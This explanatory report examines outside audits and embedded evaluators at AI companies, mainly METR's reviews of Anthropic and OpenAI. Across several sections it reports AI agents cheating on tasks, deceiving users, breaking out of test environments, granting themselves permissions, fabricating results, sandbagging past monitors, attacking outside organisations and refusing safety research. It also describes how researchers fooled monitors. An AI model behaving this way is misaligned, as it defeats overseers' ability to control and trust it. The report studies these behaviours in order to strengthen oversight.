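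| Feasible, as of January 2026 | Already | By mid-2026, with investment | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

Auditors at AAL-1 rely heavily on company attestations, which are formal written statements that something is true. They can rerun tests, but they must take the company's word that it monitors all its agents. AAL-2 is the lowest level that suits claims about coverage and process, because auditors compare records with what staff tell them and repeat some of the company's own tests. Auditors at this level can detect carelessness and selective reporting, but not a long-running effort to hide something.

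AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to withstand deliberate deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. An AAL-3 auditor would use computing records to look for large training runs that the company hadn't disclosed. At AAL-4, the evidence should be strong enough for rival governments to rely on, for example when verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

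Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, meaning companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these, such as companies that have come within three months of the best system during the past year. They don't yet recommend the two highest levels for anyone.

An AAL describes the audit, not the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The scheme also leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models, such as the start-up with the travel agent.

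### Cost and staff

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. But even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in American law, a $600,000 audit would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue. Finding qualified people is probably harder than finding the money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists, for instance in biology or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole report.

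Reading takes a lot of time too. Five people would need five weeks to read 3,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each. Some agent transcripts would take much longer, so auditors will often need AI readers, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

Companies also have to supply staff to arrange secure access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this, as companies in other industries do.

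It is also unsettled who should pay auditors and what counts as an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. Brundage has proposed pooling industry money, or letting companies pay for an auditor they don't choose. California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

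### Whether evidence should come before audits

Cotra agrees that outsiders can usefully verify safety cases and compliance, but she thinks people who are now enthusiastic about verification have the order wrong. Her objection is about loss of control, the risk that people will no longer be able to direct or stop AI systems.

She starts with the weakness of the science, which has no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. It is hard to say how large the risk could become even in the next few months, because AI that improves AI could suddenly produce much more dangerous systems.

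Cotra finds that companies' claims about this risk are far too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A statement such as "the risk of losing control of our models is very low" isn't a claim about a test result, coverage, a process or an absence. An auditor could confirm every number behind it and still not know whether the statement was true.

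Yet she believes lasting safety will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. People can't agree on such standards until they know how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well those efforts work. So the most urgent task is to produce much more concrete evidence, most of which should come from the companies themselves. Outside investigators can help by forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for creative ways to test them, as scientists do.

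Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, which she calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could form their own views on difficult scientific questions. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy them, and scientists outside the industry could participate fully in the debate over standards. These scientists would probably give more weight to safety than company employees would, because they would also suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from fast progress. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, since outsiders can't easily tell from a verdict alone whether the company hired someone competent or someone friendly.

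Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly favours risk reports that compile the evidence about danger, and warns that publishing only safety cases would distort people's understanding. Current practice makes even such reporting difficult for outsiders because, according to the forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share with the public.

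Brundage and colleagues' case for audits, written eight months before Cotra's essay, contains a strong reply to it. Some important claims are already precise enough to check, such as that the safety team approved a launch or that the released model is the one the company tested. Public evidence also can't replace private access, because companies may keep their most dangerous systems internal and withhold details that would help attackers. Apollo Research similarly argues that a company can't support a claim that a model never gamed its training without information it can't publish. Someone with access also has to check what a company left out, however much it publishes.

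Waiting for better science also carries risks. Brundage and colleagues note that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after a drug disaster in 1937 killed more than 100 people. Customers and insurers have to make decisions about AI now, and most of them couldn't interpret the raw evidence even if they had it.

The two sides agree on a lot. Both want outsiders to have deep access, choose their own methods and explain their reasoning. Brundage and colleagues don't limit auditors to the company's own claims, and they concede that no sufficiently detailed criteria for these audits exist yet. They also share Cotra's fear of friendly evaluators and warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

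Brundage and colleagues differ from Cotra mainly over what the public should see. They would accept a summary or redacted report, while she wants the evidence itself published wherever possible. Her case is strongest for broad judgements such as "the risk is low", because readers have no other way to assess the auditor's reasoning. For a narrow claim such as "the safety team approved the launch", a short statement from a trusted auditor may be enough.

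## What outside reviews have found and could say

Outside reviewers have corrected errors in AI companies' safety tests and reports and found flaws in monitoring systems. They have rarely disputed a company's overall conclusion about risk. METR wrote most of the detailed public reviews, usually under agreements that let the company approve, veto or redact the text.

### Errors that reviewers corrected

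Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes. Anyone would be able to download and retrain the model, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether a malicious user could push it past the company's danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. It worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini.

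One recommendation was to recheck ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a wrong score on it could decide whether a model counted as dangerous. The version in use had overestimated performance, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all its models.

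OpenAI kept the review narrow by accepting only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days and not asking METR whether to release the model. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered one only partly addressed. In that one, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasons for them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but couldn't tell which results would have worried the company.

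METR's October 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* corrected a claim about training. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes, relying partly on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to what it will do.

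METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including some about this kind of training pressure. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the problem, but a reviewer who accepted the first answer would have missed it.

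METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed, so it asked to interview staff who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR managed to interview only one person before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview, but one employee can't confirm every answer.

Anthropic changed its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 after a similar exchange, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic's argument treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as almost the only likely source of bad goals, although other stages of training could produce them too. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic acted on. OpenAI considers drafts confidential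 and had METR remove from its gpt-oss review a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, so readers can't make the same comparison there.

The smallest correction concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company's February risk report relied on to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development (R&D). According to Anthropic, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." To meet the threshold, the model had to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five participants had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them.

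METR's March review of Opus 4.6 repeated that all five had then changed their answers. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrected this and called the published sentence inaccurate, because Anthropic had since told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to fix the wording but published its review without waiting for the change.

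### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but often rejected much of the reasoning. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of the February report on automated R&D if it had seen only the evidence in that report.

The survey was the main reason. The most sceptical answer employees could give was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or zero. In the questionnaire, Anthropic also told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the danger level in or out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, which could have pushed them towards more reassuring answers.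 METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but had only summaries of those conversations.

METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. More broadly, it distrusted people's estimates of how much AI helps them because of its own controlled experiments on programmers' productivity.

METR also objected to Anthropic's focus on ruling out fully automated research, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

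METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. In March, METR had also said it would be less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without major incidents. Evidence from public use couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model. A lack of known incidents can also be misleading, since Anthropic took months to notice its own models' break-ins.

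One recurring disagreement over method concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 partly in simulated situations that its software generated afresh for each run, and argued that this made the tests hard to game. METR expected the model to recognise the situations as artificial anyway, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often it did so and whether that changed its behaviour. Without those measurements, METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from such tests.

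METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it used different software and detection methods for the two models. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal coding sessions with Claude, up from 10%.

The pattern continued with Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

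These reviews mostly checked whether a document the company supplied supported its own conclusion. That helps readers who lack the expertise or the unredacted text. But METR had to rely on Anthropic for much of the underlying data. For example, it couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

### Reviews that gathered new evidence

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR started from this question rather than from a company's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored agents. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

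METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the tests behind the findings, which were six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

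METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The four companies could withhold confidential facts, but they couldn't approve or block the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response to their comments. METR had to take some of the companies' statements on trust, including the statement that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Anthropic's mistaken answer in 2025 shows why a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind such a statement.

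Two other exercises tested companies' monitoring from the inside. In one, in early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI and could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks current models would find the monitors much harder to beat, because these models write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

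METR and Redwood Research ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, starting the day after OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Each organisation sent one researcher. The Straits Times reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

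The two researchers found a flaw that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitor. They also found that OpenAI's coding agents might have been able to exceed their security limits. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary in October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI's July repair of its software store had failed within days, so someone should repeat the researchers' attacks, and try variations on them, before customers rely on the fixes.

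The findings describe OpenAI's monitoring on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the pilot, so the current version could be better or have new flaws. The public summary is also much less informative than the 61-page report OpenAI received.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

In November 2026, METR published two more reviews of Anthropic, this time about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

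The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Access to unreleased models affected this estimate. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says it was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were included.

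METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic claimed that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

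"Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically correct for 1.97, but few readers would guess the number was so close. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which no outsider could have found out from the public version alone.

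The result also bears on METR's objection in May that Anthropic had considered full automation but not rapid acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who read her METR colleagues' findings, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already seemed to have been crossed. The two statements are compatible because the review covers models from July and Cotra was writing in November.

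Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

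Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

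His reason fits the material better than a general appeal to trade secrets would. But the redactions have an unusually large downside, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. For example, METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

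Some of the published evidence is weaker. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR had warned against relying on such estimates.

### Government testing

Government institutes also test agents, but the public often learns of the results from the developer. For example, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mentions a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why Opus 4.6 refused less often. It dropped the objection after Anthropic explained this privately, so readers of the report never saw the explanation.

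AISI also publishes findings itself, including the incident with Claude Mythos 5 during one of its tests. But it depends on developers for early access to their models, and that access can be very short.

In 2025, the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need the developer's permission to test them. But to test a closed model, especially before release, a government has to negotiate for access unless it has the legal power to demand it.

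### The reviews side by side

The table covers the seven reviews with the clearest public terms. METR carried out all of them, and Redwood joined it for the OpenAI monitoring pilot.

| Review | Access | Duration | Company's control over publication | Redaction statement | Main finding | Fixes verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss method, October 2025 | Draft paper, training data description, transcripts from another model | Not given | Approval required; one reference removed | A footnote describes the removal | Tests needed improvement | Partly, by reading the final paper |
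| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one structured employee interview | About ten weeks | Review before publication; no changes | Yes | Risk is low; some reasoning is overconfident | Revised text only |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Three weeks | General veto, unused; one point reworded | Yes | Risk is very low; several supporting claims are weak | Revised text only |
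| Anthropic's February report on automated R&D, May 2026 | Private supplement, survey questions | About seven weeks | General veto, unused | Yes; nothing redacted | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish it | No |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | One month | No approval of the report; could withhold confidential facts | Yes | Small rogue deployments were plausible | Not applicable |
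| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Internal code, documents, some staff | Three weeks | Could redact | Not permitted | Several new vulnerabilities | No |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, private risk report, interviews | About 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information | Yes; most of the key evidence removed | Progress roughly twice as fast; warning threshold plausibly crossed | Not applicable |

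The reviews of gpt-oss and of Anthropic's pilot and Opus 4.6 reports led companies to change a test or a document before METR published its reviews. None of those changes reversed a company's conclusion. In November, METR publicly contradicted the impression a published report gave, but Anthropic hadn't yet issued its promised reply.

### What a veto does to a favourable review

Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews of March and May 2026 entirely. It didn't, but readers might still wonder whether its power to do so makes them less believable.

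Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. A reviewer correctly clears 90% of safe models but also mistakenly clears 20% of dangerous ones. After a favourable review, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.4%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

Suppose the company can block the review and would block any unfavourable one. If this veto doesn't change the reviewer's judgement, a published favourable review still implies a 2.4% chance of danger, because the company would never block a favourable one.

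The company's veto over publication does matter if the reviewer softens the verdict to get it published. If the reviewer then clears half of dangerous models instead of a fifth, the chance that a favourably reviewed model is dangerous rises to about 5.8%. This can happen without the company ever using its veto, and readers can't detect it from the text of the review.

METR reports that it changed no conclusions in response to publication review. That is reassuring about the final edits, but METR may still have been cautious while writing. It acknowledges some such caution in the Frontier Risk Report, which no company could veto. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it seldom pushed back on redactions. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

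METR's funding protects it from some of this pressure. KSL reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. But companies give METR free access to their models, and they could still refuse it access in the future even if the veto were removed.

A veto also lets a company choose among reviewers. If it hires three honest reviewers who make independent mistakes and publishes any favourable review, a model with a published favourable review has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. The company should therefore disclose how many reviews it commissioned.

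Blocking a review does the most harm when nobody knows the review existed. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the February 2026 reports. In the example, if people knew that a review was under way and it never appeared, they should raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to about 47%. That would discourage developers from blocking reviews. METR's offer to let participants withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report had the opposite effect.

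It also matters who can block publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model. A security specialist can judge whether a paragraph would help an attacker, but communications staff are responsible for the company's reputation, so their approval gives readers more reason to suspect that a criticism was toned down.

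METR wants companies to have only the right to redact confidential information, and its agreement with Anthropic for the November reviews came close to this. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR used that freedom to publish a conclusion that Anthropic's public report had understated. But METR had much deeper access than in March or May, so it is unclear from the record whether it would have published the same conclusion if Anthropic had held a veto.

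## Evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records and staff. They can find problems that never show up in a released product, but the company decides how much they see. Anthropic gives a team from METR access close to that of its own risk assessment staff and says it can't veto the team's findings. OpenAI promised similar access in September 2026, but the four agreements it announced in November are much narrower.

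### The pledges of September 2026

Outside testing began before companies started embedding evaluators. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before release since GPT-4. But an evaluator who receives a model shortly before its release can't see how the company trained it or what its agents have been doing inside the company.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring evaluators inside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging to do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

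Most of the later disagreement is about what that phrase means. An employee can usually read colleagues' messages, ask them questions and follow up on something odd without needing permission. An assessor who can open only the folders listed in a contract will mostly find the kinds of problem that the contract's writers anticipated.

### Apollo's case for examining training

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo Research (2026) argues that ordinary tests are less informative when a model recognizes that it is being tested, so evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

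Training records avoid part of this problem, because they show what the company rewarded whether or not the model can recognise a test. If a model earned full marks on a coding task after deleting the checks it was supposed to pass, an assessor can see that training rewarded cheating.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn. It argues for outside assessment because understanding how scheming arises takes different skills from building models, and being good at it gives a company little commercial advantage. One specialist organisation could therefore build up the expertise and use it at several companies. Apollo admits that this works only if such assessments become normal practice. Relying on a single specialist also risks missing the same problem at every company.

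Apollo also argues that an outsider can examine sensitive details and publish only the conclusion. That protects the company's secrets, but readers have to rely on the outsider's judgement, which is what Cotra wants to avoid.

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess four claims, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The right-hand column gives examples of evidence that would undermine each claim.

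| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which models scored higher by secretly disabling a check |
| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | A test that does, or signs that the testers made little effort |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One real attempt in the company's logs |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A known attempt that the monitors miss |

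The claim about detectable reasoning matters most, because the claims about tests and internal use depend on it. Suppose OpenAI's agents attempted subversion 20 times in a year. If monitors have a 90% chance of catching each attempt, they are almost certain to catch at least one. If that chance is only 5%, they have about a 36% chance of catching none, and OpenAI's record would look perfect. OpenAI itself found that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, which is a reason to doubt that detection is always reliable.

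Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Even if the first report finds no problems with the training tasks, that won't establish that the model is safe, because a model could learn to deceive in a way that nobody meant to reward and no assessor recognised.

### METR's proposal of 14 October

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to answer questions about alignment, control and research. The alignment assessment examines misbehaviour inside the company. The control assessment evaluates whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. The research assessment measures how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

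The alignment assessment starts with a survey of incidents the company has recorded. METR had done this on a smaller scale in its Frontier Risk Report, which documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, these included agents that broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results or hid what they had done.

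METR had proposed in July that investigators of serious incidents establish which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer the last question from records alone, so they need to be able to rerun the model, for instance with a more damaging option available.

The next part of the alignment assessment covers whether training may have hidden evidence of worse problems. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces three lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and summarises his view that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If so, a company's incident record could improve while its models got worse.

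Suppose a monitor catches 40 cases of cheating in 10,000 runs. The company retrains the model to stop the cheating, and the monitor then catches only four. The retraining may have worked, or the model may cheat as often as before and hide 90% of it. The company's incident log would be the same either way. To find out, an assessor could run the old and new checkpoints on tasks where the test software records any forbidden action, whatever the model writes in its reasoning.

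METR said its researchers should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure, including the training code and simulation tools, much as an employee studying the same questions would (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). It also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any redactions and limits on access (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

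### Anthropic's evaluators

In September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Its planned tasks include testing models, attacking their safeguards and checking whether the models behave as intended.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They have office space and company laptops. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

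Anthropic says it can't block METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic was seeking strict editorial control, so METR's terms appear to have improved.

CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits to METR, but UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, lists the same three categories as grounds for redaction. METR can still take material into account if it can see it but not publish it, whereas it could miss a problem in material it can't see at all.

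Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. A reader who sees that an "independent evaluator" has reviewed Anthropic should therefore check the evaluator's tier.

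Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners. The comparison helps explain why a permanent presence is useful, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's policy, whereas a bank can't ask its regulator's inspectors to leave.

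METR's November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the closest thing to a first result, but Mother Jones describes it as a one-off, separate from the access Anthropic has given the six METR employees. Those employees' reports will be a better test of the arrangement because their terms give Anthropic less room to redact.

METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into three organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The investigation could show how Anthropic handles embarrassing findings.

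### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement, in which the company links the agreements to its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess the four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports |
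| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
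| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying models' internal calculations | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Within its assigned training run, METR can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment covers less than METR's October proposal, which calls for a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope. Neither assessment covers how much AI is accelerating OpenAI's research, the third part of METR's proposal.

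A single run could still be very informative. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack first appeared during training, and the largest run is a sensible place to look for more of it. But METR couldn't conclude from one clean run that OpenAI's other runs were clean.

### The terms at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms an assessor has accepted. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. But a company could also reject the people most likely to find problems, so assessment organizations should report how many of their people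 the company rejected and why.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to show it the results of one group of tests, readers will at least know that Transluce didn't see them.

Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to report a problem through Apollo without managers finding out.

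Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if the monitor's logs confirmed it. If Apollo couldn't see the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but couldn't publish the engineer's account.

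The attestation rule helps guard against employees' mistakes and requires the company to formally vouch for a fact. A false attestation about catastrophic risk could also break California and New York laws against misleading statements. But by refusing to attest, the company can keep a true, inconvenient account out of the report, so Apollo's readers should pay close attention to any refusals.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms are better than those for METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve. They are also better than those of the summer pilot, in which evaluators couldn't independently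 disclose redactions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in such a model, it couldn't tell the public.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety across the company. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, and one of its members is Christiano, who has publicly warned of catastrophic risk from AI. Transluce can therefore bypass a defensive manager. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so nobody outside OpenAI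 makes the final decision.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not "comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

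Access to Slack matters for a similar reason. A formal safety document describes what a company decided, but staff messages can show who objected, why, and how the company responded. Reading them would have helped an investigator find out why OpenAI let a hacking test continue in June after responders had noticed its agents using a software store as a message board. A company could reasonably restrict some channels to protect personal and legal matters, but that doesn't justify withholding all of them.

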